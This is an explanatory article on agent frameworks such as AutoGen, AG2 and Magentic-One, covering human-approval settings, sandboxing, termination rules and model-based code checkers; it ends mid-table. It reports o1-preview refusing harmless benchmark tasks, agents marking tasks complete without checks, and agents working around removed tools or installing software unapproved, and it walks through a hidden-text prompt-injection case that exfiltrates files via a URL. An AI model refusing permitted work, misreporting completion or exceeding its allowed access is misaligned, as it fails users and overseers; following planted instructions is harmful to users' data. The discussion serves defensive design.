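# AutoGen-style agent frameworks: design choices, safety trade-offs and human approval

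## What an agent framework does and what it leaves to the developer

An agent framework is a software library for building *agents*, which are programs in which a language model, a person or fixed code receives messages and replies or acts. The framework connects agents to models, to people, to each other and to *tools*, which are functions an agent can call to act outside the conversation, such as opening a web page, reading a file or running a program. AutoGen, an open-source framework that Microsoft Research and three universities published in 2023, is an early example, and several later systems descend from it. A developer can use a framework to build a system that works through a task by itself with a few dozen lines of code. The framework mostly leaves the developer to decide what the system may access or change and when a person must review its work.

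### How text becomes action

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a description of each available tool. The model's reply can then include a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The next reply contains either another tool request or the answer. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

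The model acts on the outside world, including the browser and the disk, only through ordinary code. That code can check, change or reject each request.

A framework calls the model, interprets the tool requests and chains the steps together, so the developer doesn't have to write that code. According to Anthropic, the extra layers can hide the actual prompts and replies, and customers often make mistakes because they have false assumptions about how the framework works. This is also a safety problem, because a developer who doesn't know whether the library runs model-written code directly on the laptop or in an isolated environment doesn't know what a bad program could delete.

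### One small task and what could go wrong with it

Suppose someone asks an agent to find last year's average price of household electricity, compare it with the prices in a spreadsheet on their laptop, and plot both. The model requests a web search, picks a result, and receives the text of the page, which includes the price. Next it requests the spreadsheet, which the file tool converts to text. Then it writes a short Python program to draw the chart, and the code tool runs the program and returns an image or an error message. If the plotting library is missing, the model receives the error and requests an installation, and the next attempt works. The whole task might take ten calls to the model, without anyone having to review them.

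Larger systems divide this work between an *orchestrator* and *worker agents*. The orchestrator, which can be an agent or code, decides which agent acts next and with what instruction. A worker agent carries out the steps it receives. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, with separate workers for using the browser, handling files, writing code and running it in a terminal.

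To judge how much harm each tool can do alone, it helps to separate actions that only read from actions that write, a distinction Willison (2025), in *Agents*, highlights from a guide by Chip Huyen. Browsing can involve both, because clicking and typing can submit a form or accept a contract. Fourney and colleagues saw their agents accept cookie agreements and website terms with no person involved. A read-only file viewer cannot destroy anything, but whatever it opens enters the conversation and so goes to whichever company runs the model. Code execution is the broadest of the three, because a program can do anything the operating system allows, such as deleting the spreadsheet, installing software or opening a network connection. It can also undermine the limits on the other tools, since a read-only file viewer protects very little if the agent also has a terminal that can write to the same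 disk.

Giving an agent several tools adds more risk than the tools carry separately. Text from a web page enters the same conversation as the user's request, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. *Prompt injection* is text in a request, web page or file that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, the page with the electricity price could also contain, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to open the user's documents and then visit a web address with their contents added at the end. If the agent has only a browser, this can cause some unwanted clicks. If it also has a file reader, it can send the spreadsheet to the attacker without executing any code, because a web address can hold data and a site's owner sees every address that visitors request. With code execution, a program could collect the whole folder and keep running afterwards. Fourney and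 colleagues expected attackers to plant such text once they anticipated agents among their readers, and Microsoft's documentation page *Magentic-One* warns users that the system may be susceptible to prompt injection from web pages.

Tools can also combine badly without an attacker. After Fourney and colleagues removed the file reader to measure how much it contributed, the remaining agents looked for an online PDF viewer when a task required reading a PDF. That workaround is resourceful in a benchmark, but with a payroll file it could end in an upload to a stranger's website.

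### The same code with a different model

Microsoft calls Magentic-One "model agnostic", meaning that the code does not depend on one model and that different agents in a team can run on different models. This feature is now common. Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, comes with connectors for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for Amazon's Bedrock service, and for Ollama, which runs models on the user's own hardware (Microsoft, 2026). In the sample code, the model's name is a single setting that a developer can change without changing the rest of the program.

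Changing the model can still change the program's behaviour considerably. Fourney and colleagues tested two versions of Magentic-One. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o in every role that needed a model, and the other used OpenAI's o1-preview for high-level planning and coding. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites, o1 refused 26% of the tasks on a copy of GitLab (a site where programmers store and share code) and 12% of the tasks that involved administering an online shop. The team gave up on scoring that version because a fair comparison was impossible. One of the refused tasks was a harmless request to create a new group and add some named members to it.

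Both models date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how current models behave. But replacing a model still removes any safeguard that consists of the model's own caution. Fourney and colleagues counted "models with strong alignment" among their protections, along with containers and close monitoring of the logs. A developer who tests with a cautious model and later switches to a cheaper one has removed part of that protection without editing any code that looks related to safety. A more cautious replacement may refuse harmless work.

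The developer can instead put the check in ordinary code between the model and the tool. This check, called *authorisation*, is enforced outside the model and determines whether a given request may perform a given operation. The developer can read and test its rules, which stay the same when the model changes, though a more capable model may find gaps that a weaker one would never have tried.

### Six choices that stay with the developer

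In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) treat much of this as configuration. With a few lines of Python, a developer can set when a conversation ends, when a person gives input and how tools execute. Six such choices account for much of the difference in safety between systems that might share the same library and even the same model.

One choice is *control flow*, the order in which agents and tools are invoked and the rule that decides that order. Anthropic separates workflows, where the developer writes the path in advance, from agents in a narrower sense, where the model directs the process. Fourney and colleagues describe a wider range. In the loosest designs, each agent decides which agent takes over. In their own system, a central orchestrator decides. In the strictest designs, the orchestrator's plan is a program that it has to follow. A fixed sequence of search, read and plot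 would handle the electricity task, and no text on a web page could add a fourth step, though it could still corrupt what happens within a step. The same sequence would fail if the price were behind a form that the developer had not foreseen.

The developer also chooses where code runs. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. It is usually a container, often built with Docker. Microsoft lists containers first among six precautions it asks users of Magentic-One to take. The introductory example from AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, switches Docker off, so any code the model writes runs directly on the user's machine. This makes the example easy to try, but people do copy introductory examples. A container protects the machine it runs on, but it doesn't protect files copied into it or, unless the developer also restricts network access, the rest of the internet.

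The developer also has to decide what each agent can access. *Least privilege* means giving each component only the access its current task requires. For the electricity task, that would be a browser without the user's saved logins, a reader that can open only one spreadsheet, and a plotting program with no network connection. Fourney and colleagues call a strict version of this principle imperative. It is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because the developer has to grant access before anyone knows the task, and it is easiest to grant everything that some task might need. Requiring authorisation for each request can narrow that access.

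A team of agents raises a problem that a single agent doesn't have, which is how far one agent should trust another's reports. Fourney and colleagues compare their orchestrator to technical support over the telephone, because it holds the plan but relies on the browser agent to describe the page and act on it. If the browser agent reports that the price was 30 cents, or that the user has already agreed to the terms, the system can accept the report as fact, require evidence such as a screenshot, or verify it with ordinary code. An unchecked report can pass on an honest mistake or a planted instruction. Failure to verify was common in their system, Magentic-One. When the researchers had GPT-4o sort the failures in the logs by cause, the second most frequent label was for tasks that the agents had marked as complete without proper checks, though the labels are rough because a model assigned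 them.

A run also needs a *termination condition*, which can be a limit on turns or time, or a message that the task is complete. One AG2 sample program uses both, stopping when a certain agent receives a message containing "DONE!" or after 20 rounds at most. A message alone is a weak condition because it relies on the model to detect that it has finished or is stuck. The most frequent failure label for Magentic-One was for agents that kept repeating unproductive actions. Most tasks already needed dozens of model calls, at perhaps several dollars and tens of minutes per task, and repeated actions add to those totals. A cap on rounds is crude, but a model's output can't override it. The cap limits spending better than it limits harm, because an agent can send the wrong email in a single step.

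Finally, the developer decides when the system must ask a person. A *human gate* is a point where the system cannot continue until a person approves, corrects or refuses, and the *approval prompt* is the request shown to that person. The developer can put a gate before every step, before none, or before selected tools, an option Microsoft (2025) built into Agent Framework. Fourney and colleagues would put it before an *irreversible action*, one that is impossible or very hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending emails or filing forms. By that rule, the system needs approval to email the electricity chart to the landlord but not to make it.

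The code also has to enforce the person's decision. In another AG2 sample, a person gives final approval to a lesson plan, and the program detects this by checking whether a message contains the word "approved". "Not approved" would pass the same check. That hardly matters for a lesson plan, but if a developer reused the pattern to authorise payments, a payment could go through after the person had refused it.

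### Dates

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, one of the first widely accessible programs of this kind, on 30 March 2023. It split a goal into subtasks and worked through them using GPT-4, a web connection and files. The AutoGen paper followed in August 2023 and introduced a general library. Fourney (2024) announced Magentic-One for Microsoft on 4 November 2024. On 11 November, AG2 began as a separate continuation of AutoGen under volunteer maintainers, with two of AutoGen's creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, as administrators. *Magentic-UI* (2025), published in July, describes an open-source application in which people work alongside agents and approve some of their actions. Microsoft introduced Agent Framework on 1 October 2025 and released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026. According to the project page of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, the original library will receive no new features, and Microsoft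 now directs new users to Agent Framework.

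## AutoGen (2023): agents that work by exchanging messages

AutoGen treats every part of a system as a participant in a conversation. Its basic unit is the *conversable agent*, a program with a role that exchanges messages with other agents and keeps a record of them. Its replies can come from a model, a person, a tool such as a Python interpreter, or a combination of these. Wu and colleagues gave every agent the same interface, so an agent's code stays the same whether a person or a model writes the messages it receives.

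This is convenient, and it also lets a developer remove a person from the system by changing one setting. The rest of the program keeps working because no other part depends on a person being there.

The library comes with two ready-made agents. `AssistantAgent` gets its replies from a model, and by default it doesn't request human input or run code. `UserProxyAgent` stands in for the user. By default it prompts a person for a reply at every turn, and it can run code and call functions. Both build on a general class called `ResponsiveAgent` in the paper and `ConversableAgent` in the documentation.

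### The two-agent loop

A run starts when the user proxy sends the task to the assistant. The assistant's default instructions tell the model to suggest Python code or shell scripts (commands for the operating system) when a task needs them, so the first reply often contains a program. Before running anything, the user proxy prompts the person, who can type a correction, end the conversation, or skip. If the person types a correction, the user proxy sends it to the assistant as its reply and doesn't run the program. If the person skips, the user proxy runs the program and sends the output or error back to the assistant, and the model writes the next message.

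AutoGen agents keep a conversation going through *automatic replies*. When an agent receives a message, the library calls that agent's `generate_reply` function and sends the result to the sender, unless the reply is empty because a termination condition holds. Wu and colleagues say this saves developers the effort of writing a separate program to direct the exchange. It also means that the conversation continues by default and needs a rule to stop it.

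In AutoGen, a person who skips a prompt by giving no input lets the code run, so someone who skips just to dismiss the prompt runs a program, perhaps without reading it. In an AutoGPT transcript that Wu and colleagues published, by contrast, the person had to type "y" to authorise a command, or "y -N" to authorise N commands in a row.

AutoGen deliberately separates writing code from running it. This lets a person or another model review the program before it runs, and lets the developer change where code runs without changing the agent that writes it.

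### Settings that decide how much runs unattended

The main setting is `human_input_mode`, which has three values. With `ALWAYS`, the agent prompts a person every time it receives a message. With `TERMINATE`, it prompts only when a termination condition holds, and the person can end the run or reply to continue it. With `NEVER`, it never prompts.

According to AutoGen's tutorial for version 0.2, the human input mode defaults to `ALWAYS` for the user proxy and `TERMINATE` for the general class. If a developer builds an executor directly from the general class, turns on code execution and leaves the mode unchanged, the system runs programs before prompting a person.

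A second setting, `max_consecutive_auto_reply`, caps the number of automatic replies in a row. If the developer doesn't set it, a class-wide default applies, which is 100 in the reference for AG2, which kept the 0.2 interface. A user proxy can run a program for each automatic reply, so this default allows up to 100 program runs between one human reply and the next. The count resets whenever a person steps in. The cap has no effect in `ALWAYS` mode, according to Microsoft's *user proxy agent* reference page, because a person can end the run at any turn. For the agent that manages a group conversation, AG2 lists a default of $2^{63}-1$, the largest signed 64-bit integer. In practice this sets no limit, so the cap has to come from elsewhere, such as a maximum number of rounds.

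The developer can also supply `is_termination_msg`, a function that takes a message and returns true or false. A typical rule looks for the word TERMINATE, which the assistant wrote after solving a mathematics problem in one of the paper's transcripts. In `NEVER` mode, the conversation ends when such a message arrives or the cap is reached, the only two conditions listed on Microsoft's *conversable agent* reference page. An unattended run therefore ends when the model outputs a message marking the task as finished, unless it reaches the cap first.

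Finally, `code_execution_config` determines whether and where programs run. Setting it to `False` turns execution off. Otherwise the developer can set a working directory, a time limit in seconds and `use_docker`. By default, `use_docker` is `True`, which runs the program in a container, while `False` runs it in the current environment. AG2 "strongly" recommends Docker, but its introductory example sets `use_docker` to `False`. The example on AutoGen's project page for version 0.2 did the same, though a comment beside the setting recommended `True`. The working directory is only where a program starts, so without a container the program can open any file that the user can open.

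### One plotting task under three modes

Wu and colleagues use the example of a chart of how Meta's and Tesla's share prices have changed since January. Suppose the first program fails because a Python package is missing, the assistant then installs the package, and the first chart shows dollars when the user wanted percentages. The human would make the following decisions.

| What the assistant sends | `ALWAYS` | `TERMINATE` | `NEVER` |
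|---|---|---|---|
| A program that needs the missing package | Person skips, program runs | Program runs | Program runs |
| A command to install the package | Person skips, command runs | Command runs | Command runs |
| The program again | Person skips, program runs | Program runs | Program runs |
| Notice that the chart is ready | Person requests percentages | Person requests percentages | Run ends |
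| A revised program | Person skips, program runs | Program runs | – |
| Notice that the new chart is ready | Person ends the run | Person ends the run | – |
| **Human decisions** | **6** | **2** | **0** |

In `ALWAYS` mode, four of the six decisions come before code runs. Of these, only the installation has a lasting effect on the machine, since it downloads and runs software from a stranger. Yet its prompt is the same as the one before a harmless plot, because this mode prompts the person whenever a message arrives, whatever the message contains. In `TERMINATE` mode, the person still gets the right chart, with two decisions instead of six, but both come after the relevant code has run. In `NEVER` mode, the package is installed with nobody watching, and the resulting chart is in dollars.

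As the dollar chart shows, people in these systems correct agents as well as grant them permission. Wu and colleagues tested this with a geometry problem that AutoGen and the systems they compared it with had all failed to solve alone in three attempts. They gave each system the same staged hints. AutoGen then solved the problem in all three trials, two versions of ChatGPT with tools each solved it twice, and AutoGPT never did. This was one problem, with hints from someone who knew the answer, so the result mostly shows that AutoGen can use a correction. But AutoGen collects corrections and permissions through the same prompt, and a user who sees the prompt as a chance to help may not notice that it is also the last check before a program runs.

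In another AutoGen design, the model decides when to involve a human expert. A student works with an assistant, which can call a function named `ask_for_expert` to bring in an expert with their own assistant. This is useful for hard homework, but it is not a required human check, because the system can carry on without the expert if the model never calls the function.

### The paper's own advice on autonomy

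Wu and colleagues recommend that developers start with `ALWAYS`, even for a system that will later run without human input, to find unusual cases and correct the instructions. Developers can consider switching to `NEVER` "once confident with small-scale success".

The first half of this advice is good, but the second half is weaker because small-scale success is weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 independent runs is $(1-p)^{20}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 14%. Twenty clean runs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight, even if the test tasks resemble the later ones. That rate might be fine for a program that draws a chart, but not for one that can delete files.

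Elsewhere, the AutoGen paper warns that fully autonomous conversations "will need to be used with care", especially in high-risk applications, and calls for fail-safes against cascading failures and exploitation. It singles out programs that change the outside world, such as those that install packages. It also warns that larger teams of agents could become hard to log and adjust, and could end in "incomprehensible, unintelligible chatter among agents". The paper leaves developers and other stakeholders to decide how much a person should be involved and when, and it lists the balance between automation and human control as a topic for future research. The library contains all the settings for such a balance, but the paper reports no experiment comparing the modes for safety.

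### Group chat and the choice of the next speaker

Two agents can take turns, but in a larger group something has to determine which agent acts next. AutoGen's `GroupChatManager` repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and sends it to all the others. A model chooses each speaker based on the conversation so far, so the control flow depends on text.

Wu and colleagues wrote 12 tasks and tested a group of four agents on them. One task was to work out the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the last 30 days and selling them at the highest, then save the result in a file. The group had a user proxy, an engineer that wrote code, a critic that reviewed it and an executor that ran it. With GPT-4, the group solved 11 tasks, while an assistant and user proxy working as a pair solved 9. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the group solved 9 and the pair solved 8.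 A gap of one or two tasks out of 12 could easily be due to chance.

The pair failed to stop properly on 9 of the tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and on 3 with GPT-4, while the group always stopped. When the researchers kept the same four agents but replaced the role-play wording of the selection prompt with a plainer description of the task, the GPT-4 score fell from 11 to 8. The wording of that prompt can presumably also change which agents act and in what order. The order matters for safety because the critic offers protection only if it speaks before the executor. Even if the model usually calls on the critic first, a developer who needs to guarantee that order has to write it into code.

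AutoGen lets developers control agents through both plain-English instructions and code. The assistant's default instructions include some control flow, but the AutoGen paper acknowledges that models don't follow all instructions perfectly, so a system needs other mechanisms to deal with faults. In the paper's chess program, two players, each a person or a model, send their moves to a "board agent". A model translates each move into standard notation, and if the move breaks the rules, the board agent returns an error and the player has to try again. When the researchers removed the board agent and instead instructed the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game.

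In tests on ALFWorld, a household simulation, the design combined model-driven agents with a fixed rule. Agents often got stuck because they tried to use an object without picking it up first. Wu and colleagues added a third agent that supplies a few basic facts about the simulated house whenever the assistant produces the same action three times in a row. This simple count caught a loop that the model had not detected by itself, and average success with GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 54% to 69% with the added agent. Part of the gain comes from knowledge of this particular test, because the researchers chose the facts after studying failed attempts.

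Code works well for these checks because the rules of chess are exact and three identical actions are easy to count. No exact rules determine whether an arbitrary program is safe to run, so the paper uses a second model to judge that.

### A model that checks another model's code

The test case is OptiGuide, a Microsoft system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen to costs if one supplier stopped shipping to one coffee roastery. To answer, it has to write and run code that changes an optimisation problem.

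In the AutoGen version, a Commander agent receives the question and passes it to a Writer, which produces the code. The Commander then sends the code to a Safeguard, which checks it for malicious programs and information leaks. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and the Writer explains the result. If the Safeguard flags it, the Commander returns the code to the Writer with the details, and the process repeats until the system has an answer or times out.

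The Safeguard partly takes over a check that people used to do. Wu and colleagues had one expert programmer answer ten questions with OptiGuide and with ChatGPT's code interpreter. Both systems got eight right, but OptiGuide took about a minute and a half per question and ChatGPT took more than four and a half, mainly because the user had to read ChatGPT's code to know where to paste it and then run it by hand. This was tedious, but it meant that a person looked at each program before it ran.

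The researchers tested whether a separate checker helps by comparing this design with a single agent that both writes the code and judges its safety. On 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe, separating the roles raised the F1 score for detecting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

F1 combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged programs that really are unsafe, and recall, $R$, is the share of unsafe programs that the checker flags. The score is

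$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The F1 score weights false alarms and missed dangers equally, which safety engineers rarely do. On a set with 50 unsafe programs, a hypothetical checker that flags 50 programs, 45 of them correctly, scores 0.90. Another that flags 60, including all 50 unsafe ones, scores 0.91. Their scores are nearly the same, even though the first checker lets five unsafe programs run and the second lets none through.

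Separating the checker from the code writer improved detection overall, but the gains don't show how many dangerous programs would still have run. It is also not entirely clear why separation helped. The AutoGen paper suggests that keeping each agent's memory separate prevents shortcuts, which is plausible because a checker with no code of its own to finish can concentrate on finding faults. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger model, and both models are now old, so a developer in 2026 can't infer from this result how much a separate checker would add.

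The retry loop introduces a weakness that a test on single programs wouldn't reveal. Suppose someone makes a harmful request, the Writer keeps producing unsafe versions, and the Safeguard has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. Real attempts are not independent, because the feedback may lead the Writer to a harmless solution or to the same program in a form that the Safeguard no longer recognises.

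Later research found that model-based checkers make errors in both directions. According to Microsoft Research's *BlueCodeAgent* article, models tend to flag safe code as vulnerable, which makes developers trust them less, and they do poorly on subtle or unfamiliar risks. In *BlueCodeAgent*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these errors by automatically generating many risky examples, deriving written principles from them, and adding code analysis to the model's judgement. This should improve the checker, but it can still be wrong, and AutoGen's *Responsible AI FAQs* advise against relying entirely on a language model for critical decisions.

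A developer can use ordinary code to send every program to the checker and block any that it doesn't approve, but can't guarantee that the checker's verdict is right. This is a particular problem if both agents use the same model and share its blind spots, or if the program contains a comment written to convince the checker that everything is in order. A checker should therefore be combined with a container, because a wrong verdict does much less damage if the program can't reach the company's files or the network.

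### Version 0.4: the executor and the person become separate agents

Users of the first versions wanted agents to be easier to reuse, and better support for debugging and large systems. In response, Microsoft rebuilt the library, releasing a preview in autumn 2024 and the full version 0.4 in January 2025. Gagan Bansal, who co-wrote the AutoGen paper, explained in a talk that the new version follows the actor model, a well-known way to program systems in which many things happen at once. Each agent is a unit that works independently and exchanges messages with other units.

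The messages are now *asynchronous*, so a sender doesn't have to wait for a reply. A runtime (a program that runs underneath the agents) delivers them, which lets agents run in different processes and even be written in different programming languages. Bansal also said that this architecture makes it easier to observe and control what agents do. A developer can watch the messages in one place, though there are more to watch when several agents work at once, and stopping one agent doesn't automatically cancel what another has already started.

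The library has three layers. Core handles the messages. AgentChat, built on Core, offers a simpler interface with ready-made agents and teams, and keeps the assistant, user proxy and group chat from the first version. Extensions adds more agents and teams, along with connections to models, code executors and other companies' software.

The biggest change for human approval is that AgentChat separates the user proxy's two jobs. In version 0.2, one agent both prompted the person and ran the code, so the prompt always came before the code ran. In AgentChat, a `CodeExecutorAgent` runs the code and the new `UserProxyAgent` only represents a person. Whether that person sees a program before it runs now depends on the order in which the developer arranges the agents. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent* describes an agent that extracts code from the messages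 it receives and executes it, and recommends using Docker. The developer therefore also has to consider where the code originally came from, for instance if a browsing agent in the same team quotes a web page.

An example on AutoGen's later project page pairs a browsing agent with a user proxy in a `RoundRobinGroupChat`, a team whose members take turns in a fixed order. After each browsing step, the person can press Enter to skip their turn or type "exit" to stop. This lets them prevent the next click, but they can't prevent one that has already happened, such as a click that submitted an order form.

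The termination condition in the same example correctly looks for the word "exit" only in messages from the user proxy, so neither a web page nor the browsing agent can end the run by using the word. The rule is as crude as the search for "approved" in AG2's lesson-plan sample, and a person who types "don't exit yet" would probably stop the run, but here the error would only waste some time.

People also take time to reply, or don't reply at all. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._user_proxy_agent* warns that the whole team stops until the person responds, and advises developers to set a time limit and return a default response if necessary. This default is easy to overlook. If it is a refusal, work is left unfinished when the user is absent. An empty message or some form of "continue" treats silence as consent, much as skipping a prompt did in version 0.2. For users who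 are usually slow to answer, Microsoft recommends termination conditions instead, so that the run can stop.

AG2 has since added a hook that requires approval for specific tools. AG2's *Approval Required* explains that a developer attaches `approval_required()` to a function, and the user then has to approve or deny each call to that function before it runs. AG2 recommends the hook for tools that send emails, change databases, make payments or delete resources, and gives the example of a function that permanently deletes a user's account. Compared with `ALWAYS` mode, this removes the prompts for harmless steps and places the remaining ones before the action. But the hook only covers calls to that function, so an agent with a code tool and access to the user database could still delete the account another way.

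## Magentic-One (2024): one orchestrator directing a browser, a file reader and a terminal

Magentic-One is a complete system that Microsoft built on version 0.4 of AutoGen. A user writes one request, and an orchestrator directs four workers until it has an answer or reaches a limit on attempts or time. No step after the request requires a person. The agents can often reach the same result in several ways, which makes the system useful but hard to contain, because restricting one function leaves the other ways open.

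### The two loops

The orchestrator keeps two written records, which Fourney and colleagues call ledgers. The *task ledger* holds what the team knows and the current plan, and an outer loop updates it. The *progress ledger* holds the orchestrator's assessment of the latest step, and an inner loop rewrites it before every action. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The orchestrator fills the task ledger with four kinds of entry: facts that the user supplied or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by reasoning or with a program, and educated guesses.
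2. It reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns steps to workers.
3. It answers five questions for the progress ledger. Has the team fully satisfied the request? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which agent should act next? What instruction should that agent receive?
4. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a stall counter goes up by one.
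5. As long as the counter is at 2 or below, the chosen worker carries out the instruction and reports back, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. If the counter exceeds 2, the orchestrator writes down what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it might do differently. It updates the facts and guesses and revises the plan. All agents then clear their *contexts* (the text that each agent works from), and the procedure returns to step 3.
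7. When the orchestrator judges that the team has satisfied the request, or the run reaches its limit on attempts or time, it reviews the full transcript and reports a final answer or its best guess.

The plan is a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow exactly. The guesses let the model use what it remembers from training without treating it as fact, and the agents can fall back on them when they get stuck or run out of time. Falling back on a guess makes sense on a benchmark, where a wrong answer usually scores no worse than a blank one, but someone who acts on the answer needs to know that it is a guess.

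A threshold of 2 allows three unproductive actions under each plan, because the third raises the counter to 3 and triggers a new plan. If the counter then restarts from zero, a run with $r$ replans can include $3(r+1)$ unproductive actions in a row, all of which could be the same action. If each action were a wrong password, a website that locks an account after five wrong passwords would lock it during the second plan.

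Ordinary code can keep the count, but a model judges whether each step is progress. Unlike the fixed rule in the ALFWorld tests, the counter therefore misses pointless steps that the model wrongly labels as progress. None of the five questions covers whether the team is allowed to take the next step or could undo it, so resetting a password after a failed login can count as progress.

Clearing the contexts lets the new plan start without the earlier messages, but it leaves the workers with only the information the orchestrator passes on. If a website has just refused automated visitors, a worker will try it again unless the orchestrator has recorded the refusal. Recovery also requires more model calls. *AgentX* (2025), which tested Magentic-One with a different set of workers, reports two extra calls when a step fails, one to update the facts and one to explain the failure so that the orchestrator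 can plan again.

### One question through both loops

One example Fourney and colleagues give is a question from GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short, checkable answers. The question is which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three Magentic-One teams work on this question at once with different plans. The run below is an illustration that joins two of those plans, with a stall between them.

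| Loop | What happens | Stall counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | The orchestrator lists the birthplaces as facts to look up and the distances as facts to derive. It plans to find both the cities and their coordinates on the web. | 0 |
| Inner | The browser agent opens an encyclopedia page and returns the list of cities. | 0 |
| Inner | The browser agent searches for one city's coordinates and gets a page without them. | 1 |
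| Inner | It repeats the search with the same words. | 2 |
| Inner | It repeats the search again. | 3 |
| Outer | The orchestrator records that the searches are failing, keeps the list of cities and plans to use a program instead. All agents clear their contexts. | 0 |
| Inner | The coding agent writes a program that uses geopy, a Python library for finding coordinates. | 0 |
| Inner | The terminal installs geopy, runs the program and returns two names. | 0 |
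| End | The orchestrator marks the request as satisfied and reports the names. | – |

The second plan starts from the list of cities because the orchestrator kept it in the task ledger. If the list is missing a president, the program will still return two plausible names, and no separate step would catch the error. The terminal has also installed software from the internet without anyone's approval.

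In one real attempt that Zhang and colleagues describe, Magentic-One took 13 minutes and 20 steps to answer this question and got it wrong. One of the three parallel teams detected that its search for coordinates had become long and repetitive, and ended the task early with an incorrect answer. Detecting a loop can therefore lead to a premature answer instead of a better plan.

### What each worker can do

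| Worker | Actions | What it can change | Limits in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Opens addresses, searches, scrolls, clicks, types, and summarises or answers questions about a page | Anything a website lets that visitor change | Can't hover, drag or watch videos |
| FileSurfer | Lists folders and opens PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video | Nothing, because its viewer is read-only | Converts files to text, so it misses figures and layout |
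| Coder | Writes and corrects programs, and analyses what other agents found | Nothing until something runs the program | Rewrites the whole program for every correction |
| ComputerTerminal | Runs Python programs and shell commands, and installs packages | Anything its operating-system account can change | Can't run code that needs API keys or outside databases |

The WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single browser action, then returns a screenshot and a written description. To click on something, its model picks from labels placed on each element in a screenshot, a technique called set-of-marks prompting. Fourney and colleagues added descriptions of content outside the visible part of the page to show the model what it might find by scrolling.

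The ComputerTerminal has no language model and runs whatever it receives, so only the Coder, the orchestrator or a check in ordinary code can prevent a dangerous command from running. It can also install packages, which lets the team gain abilities beyond those of its four listed workers. For example, a team without a PDF reader can install one.

Leaving out workers that a task doesn't need may help performance as well as safety, because unneeded agents distract the orchestrator, according to Fourney and colleagues. The 2024 system always had the same workers, but Microsoft has since rebuilt it on AgentChat, where a developer can assemble a team with only a WebSurfer, so that a task involving only web pages runs without a terminal.

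### Scores from 2024

Fourney and colleagues ran their tests between August and October 2024. Besides GAIA, they used WebArena and AssistantBench, a set of 214 web questions that each take a person several minutes. The GAIA and AssistantBench scores below are for the version that combined GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the WebArena score is for the version that used only GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Magentic-One | Best other system listed | People |
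|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 6.7% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 32.8% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| AssistantBench (accuracy) | 16.5% | 27.7% | 26.4% | – |

The accuracy measure on AssistantBench gives partial credit, and only 13.3% of Magentic-One's answers matched exactly. On WebArena, it solved 35.1% of the tasks the researchers used while debugging their set-up and 30.5% of the tasks they held back, which they took as a sign of mild overfitting.

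These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a trend in which the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, that length would grow about elevenfold in two years ($2^{24/7} \approx 10.8$). Researchers still use GAIA to study failures, though. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 104 failed GAIA cases from a newer design and attributes 64 to faulty reasoning or calculation, often after the agents had found the relevant information.

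GAIA and AssistantBench score only the final answer, and WebArena scores the answer and the state of the imitation website, so a higher score on these benchmarks wouldn't show that the agents had become safer. For example, an agent that emailed a stranger while finding a correct GAIA answer would still get full marks.

### Results without the ledgers or a worker

Fourney and colleagues tested what each part contributes by rerunning the GPT-4o version on GAIA's open validation questions with parts removed. Performance fell by 31% when they replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's group chat, which only picks the next speaker. The group chat lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to the workers as well as ledgers, so the fall can't be attributed to the ledgers alone. Removing workers reduced performance by between 21% (for the agents that write and run code) and 39% (for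 the FileSurfer). These must be relative falls, because the full GPT-4o version solved only about a third of GAIA's test questions.

In several runs, the remaining agents worked around the missing ones. For example, they searched for an online PDF viewer when the FileSurfer was missing. In another case, when the Coder and the terminal were missing, the FileSurfer opened a program and predicted its output by reasoning through the code.

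The agents still solved the task without the terminal, and did so more safely, because reading a program can't delete a file or open a network connection. Removing the file reader may have made the system less safe, because it gave the agents a reason to upload documents.

Removing a tool therefore improves safety only if the remaining tools can't cause the same harm. Before relying on a removal, a developer should list the harmful effects to prevent, such as sending data out, and check which tools can still cause them. If a browser can still upload files, the developer needs to block uploads too. The falls of 21% to 39% suggest that workarounds usually failed in 2024, but removing tools protects less as models get better at finding workarounds.

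### Risky steps with no attacker

The events below all happened during development, in containers and mostly on imitation websites. The last column is an inference about someone running the system on a laptop with a browser logged in to their accounts.

| What the agents did | What stopped them | Would it stop them on a user's laptop? |
|---|---|---|
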